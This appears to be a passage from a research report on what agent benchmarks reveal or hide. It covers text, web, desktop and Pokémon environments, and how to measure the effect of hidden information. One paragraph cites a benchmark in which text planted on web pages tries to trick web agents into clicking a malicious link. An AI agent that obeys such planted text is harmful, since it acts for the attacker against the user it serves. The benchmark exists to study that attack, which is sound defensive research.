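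Stronger models have also had trouble wording commands. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both models kept writing commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise and got stuck repeating them, so the researchers reported no score for either. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues found that letting their agent try up to five alternative wordings after a failed command raised its success rate in familiar rooms of the text game from 19% to 40%.

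The observability gap for the list therefore partly measures how well an agent can write commands. That matters if the real system will also need exact commands, but if it will have its own menu, as many apps do, supplying the list may be reasonable.

### Facts and plans the engine could supply

The game engine, TextWorld, could reveal much more than the list. Its source code has options to provide the names and types of everything in the game, and it tracks a sequence of commands that would win from the current position. By default, it provides only the story text.

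The ALFWorld prompts printed in Che and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Reading is not Reasoning* contain the task, the number of steps taken, some recent observations and actions, the current observation and, in most cases, the list of admissible actions. They don't include the engine's facts or a winning plan. Other setups may differ. For instance, Kumar and colleagues deliberately gave their agents a list of possible object locations.

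Expert plans are more common in training. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* ran ALFWorld's built-in expert on the training games and kept the runs that succeeded, about 1,000 demonstrations with an average of 17 actions each. Li, Yan and Mortazavi say the test tasks take 5 to 15 steps, so in many of these runs the expert was probably searching for objects instead of going straight to them. Either way, a model that learns from such demonstrations sees no plan during the test, but it has practiced ALFWorld's routines and has a good idea of where the game puts things. An inventory should record this separately from what the agent reads while it is being scored.

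The inventory should also include how much history the prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues' trained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 96.30% of tasks, averaged over three training runs, even though it was given only its two most recent steps. An agent can manage a long search with so little history if it always searches in the same order, because it can work out where to go next from its current position. A high ALFWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can remember what it has seen.

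### The 2020 scores and a 2026 score of 97%

Shridhar and colleagues tested the same agent, BUTLER, in three settings. It had learned all six types of task in the text game and had no further training in 3D.

| Setting | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| 3D, with perfect object detection and instant travel | 37% | 26% |
| 3D, with a learned detector and a route planner | 19% | 10% |

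The first drop, from 35% to 26% in new rooms, may come partly from seeing less, because even a perfect detector can label only what is in the picture. But the physical rules changed too. The text game lets an agent put a large pot in a small microwave, which the 3D simulator doesn't allow. This kind of difference could matter a lot. An agent trained only to cool objects succeeded on 91% of its tasks in new rooms in the text game but only 27% in 3D, even with perfect detection.

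The way the researchers chose the agent probably added to the drop. They trained eight copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the best text score on each test set. That copy was probably a little lucky in the text game, and the luck wouldn't carry over to 3D. The paper also attributes the drop to detection errors and collisions, which is puzzling because this version of the agent had perfect detection and didn't have to walk anywhere.

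The second drop, from 26% to 10%, comes closer to measuring perception. But the researchers replaced the perfect detector and the instant travel at the same time, so part of the drop may have come from problems moving through the room.

Scores on the text version have since risen close to the maximum. Li, Yan and Mortazavi report that their system, GiG, completed 97% of the 134 tasks in new rooms, both with Qwen3-235B and with DeepSeek-R1. ReAct scored 61% with Qwen3-235B. GiG converts each observation into a diagram of where objects are, and adds to it as the agent explores. The diagram helps the agent remember, but contains only what the agent has already seen.

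This is a large improvement on the 35% that BUTLER scored in the text game, but it can't be compared with BUTLER's 10% in 3D, because GiG never had to recognise an object in an image or fit a pot into a microwave. GiG uses fixed rules to turn observations into diagrams, which works because ALFWorld builds its sentences from templates. BUTLER's losses can't be used to estimate GiG's score in 3D either, since a different agent would lose different amounts. Chen and Chen's search script solved all of these games, so even a perfect score doesn't require a language model.

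### The same agent with text and with images

*RoboAgent* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it tests one agent on both versions of ALFWorld. In the visual version, a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, has to find objects in the picture and describe them. For the text version, the researchers replaced these steps with simple look-ups. For example, the agent decided whether an apple was present by checking for "apple" in the latest list of objects.

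The agent did better with text, and the researchers concluded that recognising objects and their properties was still one of the main limits on its planning. The comparison isn't quite matched, because they had to change the agent as well as its observations. But they changed only the parts that the text makes unnecessary, so the result is still reasonable evidence that ALFWorld's text removes a substantial amount of perceptual work.

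Even a score on visual ALFWorld may not show that an agent can interpret images. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) points out that this version supplies a text description with each image, so a model may rely on the text and largely ignore the picture. The researchers therefore removed the text. Two papers could both report results on "visual ALFWorld" even if one agent had to recognise a mug in the image and the other could read the word "mug". During training, the researchers also subtracted a point whenever the agent chose a command outside the admissible set, although the standard 3D version doesn't supply such a set.

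### Benchmarks that describe the whole scene

Some household benchmarks reveal much more than ALFWorld does. Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark from 2024, gives the model a structured description of the scene that lists every object, its current state and all its possible states. A washing machine, for example, might be off, with "on" as another possible state. In one part of the benchmark, the model uses this description to turn a request into a precise goal, such as "the soap is in the washing machine and the washing machine is on". Other components then plan the actions. The model doesn't have to look for the washing machine, recognise it or work out that it can be switched on.

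The description also reveals that the task is possible. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the task is impossible, by changing either the request or the scene in prompts from the benchmark. In some prompts, they removed an object that the task needed. In the most extreme version, they replaced the objects with those from an unrelated scene, so a request to do the laundry might come with only a table and a plate. The correct response was to produce no plan.

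In one of the two simulators, 1.5% of the objects in Llama 3.3 70B's answers weren't in the scene. This share rose to 22.8% when a needed object was missing, and to 37.6% when the whole scene was wrong. The shares for Gemini 2.0 Flash were much lower, at 0%, 2.2% and 6.0%. These are old models, and a current one might do better still. But the experiment shows that a model may not use a complete description even when it has one, and that a benchmark made up entirely of possible tasks can't test whether a model will notice an impossible one.

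One of the changes is less convincing as a test of whether the model understands the scene. The researchers replaced object names with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine", and counted the original name as an error. A model that uses the original name has still understood what is in the room, though its answer might break a program that accepts only the new name.

A benchmark can even show an agent the results of its actions before it takes them. Li, Yan and Mortazavi also tested GiG on Robotouille, a cooking simulator in which the agent can see everything. At each step, the prompt described the kitchen, listed the valid actions and showed what the agent would observe after each one. These previews made little difference for Qwen3-235B, which completed 90 of 100 tasks without them and 93 with them. The researchers left the previews out for ALFWorld, where the results of actions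 aren't known in advance. A preview of "open drawer 5" taken from the game engine would have shown the agent the candle before it opened the drawer.

PARTNR, a household benchmark discussed in a later section, lets researchers choose whether the state is visible or partly hidden.

### Text worlds with a local view

ScienceWorld and BabyAI reveal less about the layout than ALFWorld does. An ALFWorld task takes place in a single room, and the agent knows from the start where it can look. In ScienceWorld and BabyAI, the agent may have to find the right room before it can look for the right object.

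Both benchmarks test exploration more thoroughly than ALFWorld, but they still give the agent exact labels for whatever is in view, so they don't test whether it could recognise the same objects with a camera.

Che and colleagues tested models on ScienceWorld without giving them a list of admissible actions. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 0.73% of attempts, and none of the trained versions reached 2%. The untrained model failed to carry out a valid action on 86% of its steps, too often for exploration to matter much, so these scores should not be attributed mainly to the hidden rooms.

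The prompt did give the models some help by listing 25 kinds of command with short explanations. One of these commands, "focus on", has no equivalent in a real laboratory. It tells the simulator which object the agent considers relevant, and the prompt includes a note that many tasks can't be scored without it. Disclosing this grading rule is reasonable, since an agent could hardly be expected to discover it through experiments.

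## Checking what web and computer-use benchmarks reveal

The same inventory works for agents that use websites and office software, but it is harder to tell what these agents have read. In ALFWorld, a closed drawer clearly hides its contents. A web page can continue below the bottom of the screen, and the site stores far more than any page displays. Researchers can also choose the format the agent receives a page in, and each format leaves out different details.

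### What WebArena gives the agent

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and store-management software. They filled these sites with data from real ones and wrote 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, plan a route and add it to a file in the right code repository.

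At each step, the agent receives the address of the current page, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus. The content can be a screenshot, HTML (the code from which the browser builds the page) or an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It gives each element's role, such as link or button, and its text and properties.

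WebArena lets researchers present a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and supply either the whole page or only the part that fits in the browser window. A WebArena score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these six observations the agent received.

WebArena can also number every element. If the outline contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent can enter "click [1582]" without working out where the button is on the screen. This helps less than ALFWorld's list of admissible actions, because some numbered elements won't work, such as a button that is disabled or covered by a pop-up.

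### The visible part, the whole page and the database

In one WebArena task, the agent has to look inside the user's past orders to find when they last bought shampoo. Suppose the shop lists ten orders per page, newest first, with only their dates and totals, and the most recent order with shampoo is the 14th. The screen fits five orders at a time. Each order has its own page, where a person would have to scroll down to see the products.

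An agent that starts on the first page of orders and receives only the visible part of each page needs 44 steps. It opens 14 orders, scrolls down once in each and returns to the list 13 times. It also scrolls once in the list, moves once to the second page and gives its answer. An agent that receives whole pages as outlines doesn't have to scroll, so it needs only 29 steps. It still has to open all 14 orders, because the list doesn't show what is in them. An agent that could search the shop's database would need two steps, a query and an answer.

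*Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) allowed 30 steps for each WebArena task. Within that limit, the agent given whole pages would succeed and the agent given only the visible part would fail, even though both searched in the same order and remembered everything they read.

| Part of the task | Visible part of the page | Whole page as an outline | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a menu to find the link to past orders | Needed | Sometimes avoidable, if the outline includes closed menus | Not needed |
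| Scrolling | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Opening each order | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Recognising shampoo from a picture | Needed if the agent has a screenshot and the name is unclear | Not needed if the picture has a good description | Not needed if the shop records the type of product |

A whole-page outline contains what is on one page but not the database behind it. WebArena gives each user account its own permissions and history, so some of the database may not appear on any page the agent can open. The grader has wider access and, in the museum task, checks the contents of the repository directly. An outline would also omit hidden side effects like those in World of Workflows unless a page happened to display them.

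Even an agent that is shown whole pages has to move around a site and remember what it has read. Kwon and Lee analysed 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites and found that the page changed between 22% of pairs of consecutive actions. Most of each page was irrelevant to the task. The average page had 2,473 elements, but the median number of actions on a page was six.

### What an outline leaves out

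An outline makes perception much easier for the agent, as ALFWorld's sentences do, but its quality depends on the people who built the site or app. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that, in the newer collection of screens it covers, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, as did 73% of input controls. Some of the unlabelled elements may have been decorative, but the others leave gaps in the outline. For example, an agent may read only that a page contains an image where a person would see a bottle of shampoo.

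*OSWorld-Human* (2025) notes that an outline can also include elements that a person can't see. Screenshots can leave out information. For example, a screenshot may show the word "Send" but usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a working button (*Tactile*, 2026). An outline may include that information, though it can be out of date or wrong.

Whether a page outline counts as privileged information depends on where the agent will work. An agent in an ordinary browser can usually get one. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated hospital and insurance websites. Their outline labels each element with an identifier of the kind programmers add for testing, and they acknowledge that real systems typically don't expose these identifiers. An agent that relied on them might do worse at a real hospital. The researchers also left out security checks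 and session timeouts, which would make the real work harder however the page was presented to the agent.

### The same pages in different formats

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether text planted on web pages can trick agents into clicking a malicious link, but it also includes a small test of whether adding screenshots to an outline helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on a copy of Google Calendar about 105 times with the outline alone and about 105 times with both. It completed the ordinary task in 12.5% of runs with the outline alone and 8.6% with both, which is not a significant difference.

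A test this small can't show that screenshots make no difference. If the runs were independent, the results would be compatible with screenshots lowering success by 12 percentage points or raising it by 4. But the runs probably weren't independent. The benchmark pairs three calendar tasks with 35 versions of the planted text to make 105 combinations, so each condition seems to have repeated the same three tasks. The model also failed about nine times in ten with or without screenshots. If something else usually caused these failures, a better view of the page could not have helped much.

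Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Read More, Think More*. They ran each model on the same 330 tasks in each format, using WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists.

| Model | Outline | Outline and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
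| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | Not tested (no image input) | 27.6% |

Screenshots raised success in seven of the eight settings tested, by at most 6.7 points. Most of the individual gains could be due to chance, but together they suggest that screenshots helped a little. Replacing the outline with HTML had much larger effects, raising success for some models and lowering it for others.

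The HTML was more than eight times as long as the outline and included details of the page's layout, such as which elements lay on top of others. A person sees this at a glance. With HTML, the models tried to click on covered elements less often. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the stronger models used the layout details to avoid these mistakes, though they didn't test this by removing the details. With the longer text, gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that didn't exist, so only some models could benefit from the extra information.

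Part of the difference came from formatting, since the outline used indentation and the HTML used tags. When both used tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell from 17.5 points to 13.3.

They also tested memory by adding the outlines from the previous four steps to the prompt. This raised GPT-5.1's score by 3 points at high reasoning effort and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 39.4% with a small reasoning budget. Published scores on the same website and in the same format can therefore differ because one harness keeps more of the earlier steps in the prompt than another.

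Kwon and Lee's system reorganises the outline of a page by grouping elements with the same purpose, such as product previews, and labelling each group. It then shows the agent the full contents of the groups that seem relevant and only the labels of the rest. The agent can ask for everything if it needs to. Across four models on WebArena, average success rose by 2.3 points and observations became 43% shorter.

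All four models improved, but each gain was small. When the researchers added the system to two existing agent designs, one lost 0.8 points and the other gained 0.7. In a smaller test of 165 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 80 with the ordinary outline, 83 with the grouped one and 89 with the complete system. The grouping added no new information about the website, but it left the agent with less to interpret. A score that changes when the format changes is therefore weak evidence about how much hidden information matters.

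### Giving the agent more steps

Another way to deal with hidden information is to let the agent look for it. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a hotel. An agent that thinks hard about the first hotel it finds may miss a better one on a page it never opened, and more thinking won't reveal what is on that page.

One experiment ran Gemma 3 12B on 62 WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps. Whenever the agent announced that it had finished, a prompt told it to think again and allowed it to continue. This raised the success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Using the same amount of computation for longer reasoning at each step, or for choosing among several proposed actions, added less than 3 percentage points.

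A 5-point gain on 62 tasks is only about three extra tasks, and some of it may not have come from new information. In one example, the agent saw the right address on the page and stopped, then realised that the task was to change the address. It already had the information it needed but had misunderstood the request. Repeated checking also sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

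The researchers then trained the model with a gradually increasing step limit, which raised its WebArena score by 8 points over the untrained version. They report that the trained agent learned to start new searches and backtrack on complex tasks while taking direct routes on simple ones.

### From web pages to whole computers

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks on a full desktop, with spreadsheets, email, image editing and other programs. The agents control the mouse and keyboard directly. GPT-4o completed 11.4% of the tasks with a text outline of the screen, 5.0% with screenshots and 11.2% with both. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better with screenshots than with an outline. People completed about 72%.

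A newer comparison also favours the outline, at least for a fairly small model. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks, with two attempts at each. The model succeeded on 7.0% with screenshots and 15.6% with an outline. A shorter outline, which removed duplicates and separated pop-up windows from the background, raised the success rate to 20.7%.

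In one example, a privacy notice covered a flight-booking page. With a screenshot, the agent recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong place. With the ordinary outline, it didn't realise that the notice was blocking the page and tried to use the elements behind it. The shorter outline put the notice in its own section, and the agent dealt with it correctly.

The model scored 10.8% in every format on the 93 tasks that involved several applications, so making the screen easier to read didn't help it with those tasks.

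More recent models have largely solved the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes reported scores above the human level for several models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore introduced 108 longer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. All the models tested received screenshots. When the benchmark was released in June, the best score was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8.

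One of the new tasks is to submit an expense claim. The agent must recover the employee's details from an earlier report and match receipts in the email account with charges in the bank account. A new email may arrive while it is working and change what it should submit. Agents did worst on tasks that required recovering unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicting records or noticing changes. An outline of the current window wouldn't supply an employee number from last month's report, so these problems would remain in either format. But the new tasks are also much longer than the old ones, so the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% can't be attributed to hidden information alone.

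"Screenshot-only" describes what the harness sends to the agent after each action, but the agent may also be able to get information in other ways. In OSWorld 2.0, agents could open a terminal and print the contents of a file, and terminal commands made up about a quarter of their actions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. This can be a good way to do the job, but an agent that reads a spreadsheet's data from a file doesn't have to find and read the right cells on the screen. An inventory of what a benchmark reveals therefore has to include the files and services the agent can reach.

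Recent benchmarks still differ in what they show agents by default. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in its main experiments because outlines aren't equally available on every platform. *DSAgentBench* (2026) normally supplies both screenshots and outlines. *WindowsWorld* (2026) includes tests with both but none with the outline alone, on the grounds that outlines are often incomplete for professional software.

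In OSWorld-Human's tests, adding an outline tended to reduce steps but made tasks take longer, because the computer had to generate the outline and the model had to read it. An agent with an outline could therefore look better under a step budget than under a time limit.

### Why earlier web scores were too high

In 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Human judges found that four of the agents each succeeded on about 30% of tasks, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 reached 56% and OpenAI's Operator 61%.

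The evidence mostly points to causes other than observability. WebVoyager covered only 15 websites, and many of its tasks were easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. People mistakenly took the WebVoyager score as evidence that agents could navigate websites, which a search engine spares them from doing. Search results aren't privileged information, because anyone can use a search engine.

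Grading was the other main problem. WebVoyager used a language model to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and it often accepted false statements in the agent's final answer. Automatic grading can also make scores too low. In a set of WebArena runs that Xue and colleagues reanalysed, Claude 3.7 had a success rate of 55.1% according to human judges but 30.8% under WebArena's own rules. That 24-point difference is larger than any gap between formats in the WorkArena table above.

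Xue and colleagues didn't run the same agents with more and less of each page visible, so they can't rule out that observability had some effect. But Operator's mistakes suggest that limited observability wasn't the main difficulty. Nearly 58% of them involved filters and sorting, such as choosing the wrong price range or forgetting to apply a filter. Operator also sometimes missed an unusual feature of a website, which is closer to failing to find hidden information.

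Later results also depended on the model and harness. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness scored highest of 22 model-harness combinations on Online-Mind2Web, at 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with SeeAct and 40.0% with the Browser-Use harness.

### Four benchmarks compared

In some benchmarks, the agent calls software tools instead of using a screen or web page. Bedi and colleagues describe MedAgentBench, in which agents handle clinical tasks through a standard programming interface for medical records. Tools like these can give an agent nearly direct access to the database. If the shop in the shampoo example had a tool for searching past orders by product, the agent could replace 14 visits to order pages with one call. Success with the tool would be good evidence that the agent could do the job where such a tool exists, but not that it could use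 the shop's website.

| Benchmark | What the agent is given | What is hidden | Who does the perceiving | Are valid actions supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, text game | Every place to search, and the full contents of each open place it visits | The contents of closed containers | The simulator | Yes, in many setups |
| WebArena, whole-page outline | The address, the open tabs, and the text and labels on the current page | Other pages, the database, and pictures without descriptions | The browser, using labels that the site's developers wrote | Partly: the elements have numbers, but some may not work |
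| OSWorld 2.0, screenshots | An image of the current screen | Anything the agent hasn't scrolled to, opened or read from a file | The model | No: the agent chooses where to click and what to type |
| MedAgentBench, tool calls | The data that each call returns | Records the agent hasn't requested | The programming interface, which returns data as text | Partly: the interface defines the kinds of call, but the agent fills in the details |

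## How to test the same agent with and without the hidden information

An inventory shows what information a benchmark reveals. To measure how much the score depends on that information, an evaluator can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. The difference between the two scores in this matched comparison is the observability gap for that information.

### The steps in order

The evaluator starts by choosing one kind of information to hide, preferably something the agent won't have in real use. For a household robot, that might be the location of the object it has to fetch. In the revealed condition, every prompt includes a line such as "egg 1 is in fridge 1". In the hidden condition, that line is missing, so the agent has to open containers until it finds the egg.

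The next step is to confirm that the tasks depend on the hidden information. If the egg is on the countertop in front of the agent, the extra line giving its location adds nothing, and the task can't contribute to the gap between the two scores.

Everything else has to stay the same: the model and its reasoning settings, the tools, the harness, the step budget and the starting state of each task. The starting state is easy to overlook because many simulators place objects at random. If an egg is in the fridge in one run and in the ninth cabinet in the other, that alone could explain the whole difference in results. Most simulators can repeat a placement if given the same random seed, the number they use to generate random choices.

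The evaluator then runs every task in both conditions, ideally more than once, because a model may choose different actions when given the same prompt again. An agent trained only on prompts that contain the information may also do badly without it because the new prompts differ from those in its training.

The results should include success, steps and time, since an agent can improve on one and get worse on another. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI systems raced through the opening part of the video game Pokémon Emerald. The winning system took 1,608 actions and 40 minutes. Another took 649 actions, the fewest of any system that finished, but it needed just over two hours and came fifth, because the game kept running while its model was reasoning. Revealing information can have a similarly mixed effect. In OSWorld-Human,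 page outlines tended to save steps but make tasks take longer.

### Does the task depend on what is hidden?

A task may be called partially observable even though the agent can solve it from what it is shown. Gupta and colleagues argued that this was true of most tasks in earlier office benchmarks.

A tester can check whether a task depends on a hidden fact by changing that fact and replaying the commands that worked before. For example, the tester could move an egg from the fridge to a cabinet. The task depends on the egg's location if the old commands now fail, and doesn't if they still succeed. This check doesn't use a language model, so a model's weaknesses can't affect the result.

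Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose a score-based check for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. They call a test world memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. A large gap between the scores means that an agent could do better by remembering and combining what it has seen. If there is no gap, a higher score may come from something other than better handling of hidden information.

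Their example is the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. An agent could receive three different amounts of information:

| What the agent sees | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Whether its last shot hit | Remember every earlier shot, and work out where the ships could be |
| A grid of all its hits and misses | Work out where the ships could be |
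| The grid and the ships' positions | Fire at the ships |

The gap between the top two rows shows how much a perfect record of past shots helps, and the gap between the bottom two shows how much it helps to know facts that a player can otherwise learn only by shooting. Even a perfect player who can't see the ships often can't match the score of one who can, so for comparison Tao and colleagues used the average score of a programmed player that calculates the best shot from its past hits and misses.

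Some popular tests failed their check. In one group, a simulated robot learns to walk while researchers hide either the positions or the speeds of its joints. More often than not, an agent with a memory that saw only one of these beat an agent without a memory that saw both, even though seeing both should help. Since the agents also differed in design, the result doesn't show that hiding information helped. Tao and colleagues conclude that the agents were struggling with something other than missing information. The size of the neural network and the number of parallel simulations used in training also changed the scores, so they recommend fixed settings for each test world.

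They also adjusted their test worlds to produce a clear gap. Crafter, a survival game, already shows only part of its world, and they removed the inventory display as well. They left out one maze because it was too hard for all three learning methods they tested. If an agent fails both with and without the hidden information, the gap will be close to zero no matter how much the task depends on that information.

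The replay check can help explain a small gap, such as o1's on the lockbox. If the old commands fail after the fact changes, the task depends on that fact, and the gap has some other cause.

### What else can change along with the information

A prompt that contains the full state can be many times longer than one that doesn't, and the extra length alone can lower a model's score. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, found that including many old maps in the prompt made models confused and prone to going in circles, so they supplied only the current map and the one before it. If the extra length lowers an agent's score by 10 points and the information raises it by 15, the measured gap will be only 5 points. To keep the two prompts similar in length, the evaluator can keep each line about the hidden state in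 both and blank out only the answer in one, as in "egg 1 is in: unknown".

The line "egg 1 is in fridge 1" gives the agent the egg's location and also reveals that the egg matters. A list of where all 60 objects are contains the same fact, but the agent has to pick it out. The two formats could therefore produce quite different gaps between the agent's scores with and without the information. Blanking out only the location ("egg 1 is in ___") in the version without the information helps, because the agent then knows in both conditions that the egg's location is important. If the real system will supply a complete list, the evaluator should test with one.

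An agent may fail the hidden version of a task because it has too few steps to find the information, however well it searches. In the example of the ten closed containers, even an agent that searches in an orderly way scores 90 points lower on the hidden version when it has a budget of five steps. A budget of 23 steps would remove that gap. Some facts can't be found at any budget, such as a password that isn't stored anywhere the agent can look. A task that hides such a fact tests whether the agent recognises that it is stuck.

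If the harness adds everything the agent has seen to a map and includes the map in each prompt, the hidden condition no longer tests the agent's memory. Including the map is reasonable if the real system will have one too, but the gap between the two conditions then measures the model and the map together.

If an evaluator hides an object's location, the list of valid commands and the agent's history together, they can't tell how much each contributed to a 40-point gap in scores. Testing each on its own may not be enough, because two facts can be useful only in combination. With two kinds of information, a complete test needs four conditions: both revealed, both hidden, only the first revealed, and only the second revealed.

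### The Pokémon harnesses

In 2025, several projects had language models play Pokémon games in public, and people compared the models by how far they got. In these games, the player explores a large world of towns, caves and mazes while collecting and training creatures. The models saw screenshots, but their harnesses also supplied data taken from the game. Karten and colleagues list what each project provided around the middle of that year:

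| Project | Game data supplied with the screenshot | Help with navigation and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, which squares the player can walk on, condition of the player's team | A pathfinding tool, and notes stored in files |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, condition of the team, money, colours of the map squares | A small map that the model builds, a list of goals, and a notepad |
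| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, properties of the map squares, and which ones are passable | A pathfinding agent, the ability to run code, a notepad, and map markers |

At one point, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in Pokémon, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this didn't settle which model was better. Both models were bad at reading the screen, and Gemini had more detailed text labels and a text version of a map. Even people who had followed both runs closely disagreed about which model had more help with finding its way. The post suggests that Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, but a reader replied that Claude's tool could reach only places on the current screen, while Gemini's could plan a route across everything it had explored.

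The Gemini project's developer agreed that the runs weren't comparable, because the two models had different tools and received different information. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's information page, asks readers not to treat the run as a benchmark. The developer had also changed the harness during Gemini's first run. Gemini solved one difficult maze after gaining the pathfinding agent, which suggests that the agent helped, but nobody reran the game from the same point without it.

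Some later benchmarks supply even more. *Orak* (2025), a collection of video games for testing agents, reads the map, the player's coordinates and the inventory from Pokémon Red's memory and converts them to text. It also has a command that finds a route to any coordinates and follows it. An agent with these aids doesn't have to read the screen or plan a route.

Karten and colleagues ran five models in the same harness up to the first major opponent in Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours. Using the same harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't measure an observability gap, because the game data stayed the same. They also tried general-purpose programming harnesses, such as Claude Code, which received the same kinds of game data, but agents using these often lost track of their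 progress. Results can therefore differ greatly between two harnesses even when both give the model the same information.

One team in the competition avoided using hidden game data. Its pathfinding tool worked only from squares the agent had already seen. This was the system that needed just 649 actions. The agent had to discover the map itself, but the team gave it a guidebook that explained where to go next and which creature to choose, along with pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart.

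In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with a more helpful harness. The model and the harness both changed, so this isn't a matched comparison. But the new model did better with less help, so extra information can't explain the improvement. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze points out that Anthropic didn't publish the harness or the number of steps and attempts, so we don't know how many more steps or attempts the model needed without the extra data.

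Another drawback of testing with a famous game is that the model may already know the facts the evaluator is trying to hide. In the Gemini project, a second copy of Gemini regularly used what it had learned about the game in training to suggest next steps, though its advice was often wrong. An unfamiliar maze makes it easier to control what the agent knows.

### Mazes and grids

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes two versions of a text maze. In the fully observed version, the agent reads the goal's coordinates, its own coordinates and which sides have walls. In the partially observed version, it reads only which sides have walls. Many corners have walls to the left and below, for example, so the agent has to use its past moves to work out which one it is in. The two prompts differ by only a couple of short sentences, so the difference in length is unlikely to affect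 the results much.

The design hides two facts together, the agent's position and the goal's. Knowing that the goal is at position 8, 6 is of little use to an agent that doesn't know where it is, so revealing either fact alone might help much less than revealing both. The "fully observed" version also leaves out the layout of the maze beyond the nearest walls. An agent trained in the maze can learn the layout, but a language model seeing it for the first time would still have to explore.

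Sandfuchs and colleagues tested nine models on a grid of 19 by 21 squares. The agent sees the 5-by-5 area around it and chooses one move at a time. It must reach a goal within 400 moves, about one for every square, which is enough for a thorough search. The three layouts were a single barrier, an S-shaped channel with several dead-end bays, and a maze. The table gives the average number of moves in successful attempts when the prompt included five example moves. Each model had 13 attempts at each layout.

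| Layout | Shortest route | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single barrier | 26 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| S-shaped channel | 25 | 44 | 46 | Never reached the goal |
| Maze | 24 | 32 | 40 | 50 |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal every time, and GPT-5-mini did too in the other two layouts. The remaining six models succeeded in at most 31% of attempts in the channel and 54% in the maze. Random moves succeeded in 3% of attempts in the channel and 8% in the maze.

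Although the agent's view is limited, the harness tells it exactly where it and the goal are, shows it the area around the goal from the start, and keeps a map of every square the agent has seen. The agent doesn't need to work out where it is or remember where it has been, so the test mainly covers one part of partial observability, choosing a route through unknown territory.

The study doesn't measure an observability gap either, because no model received the complete map. GPT-5 took 19 more moves than necessary in the channel. Some of these were probably unavoidable, since no agent can know that a bay is a dead end before looking into it, and others may have been mistakes. Running the same models with the complete map would show how many of the extra moves disappear. The comparison would be unusually clean, because the prompt already marks each unknown square with a question mark, and replacing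 these with walls and open squares wouldn't change its number of characters.

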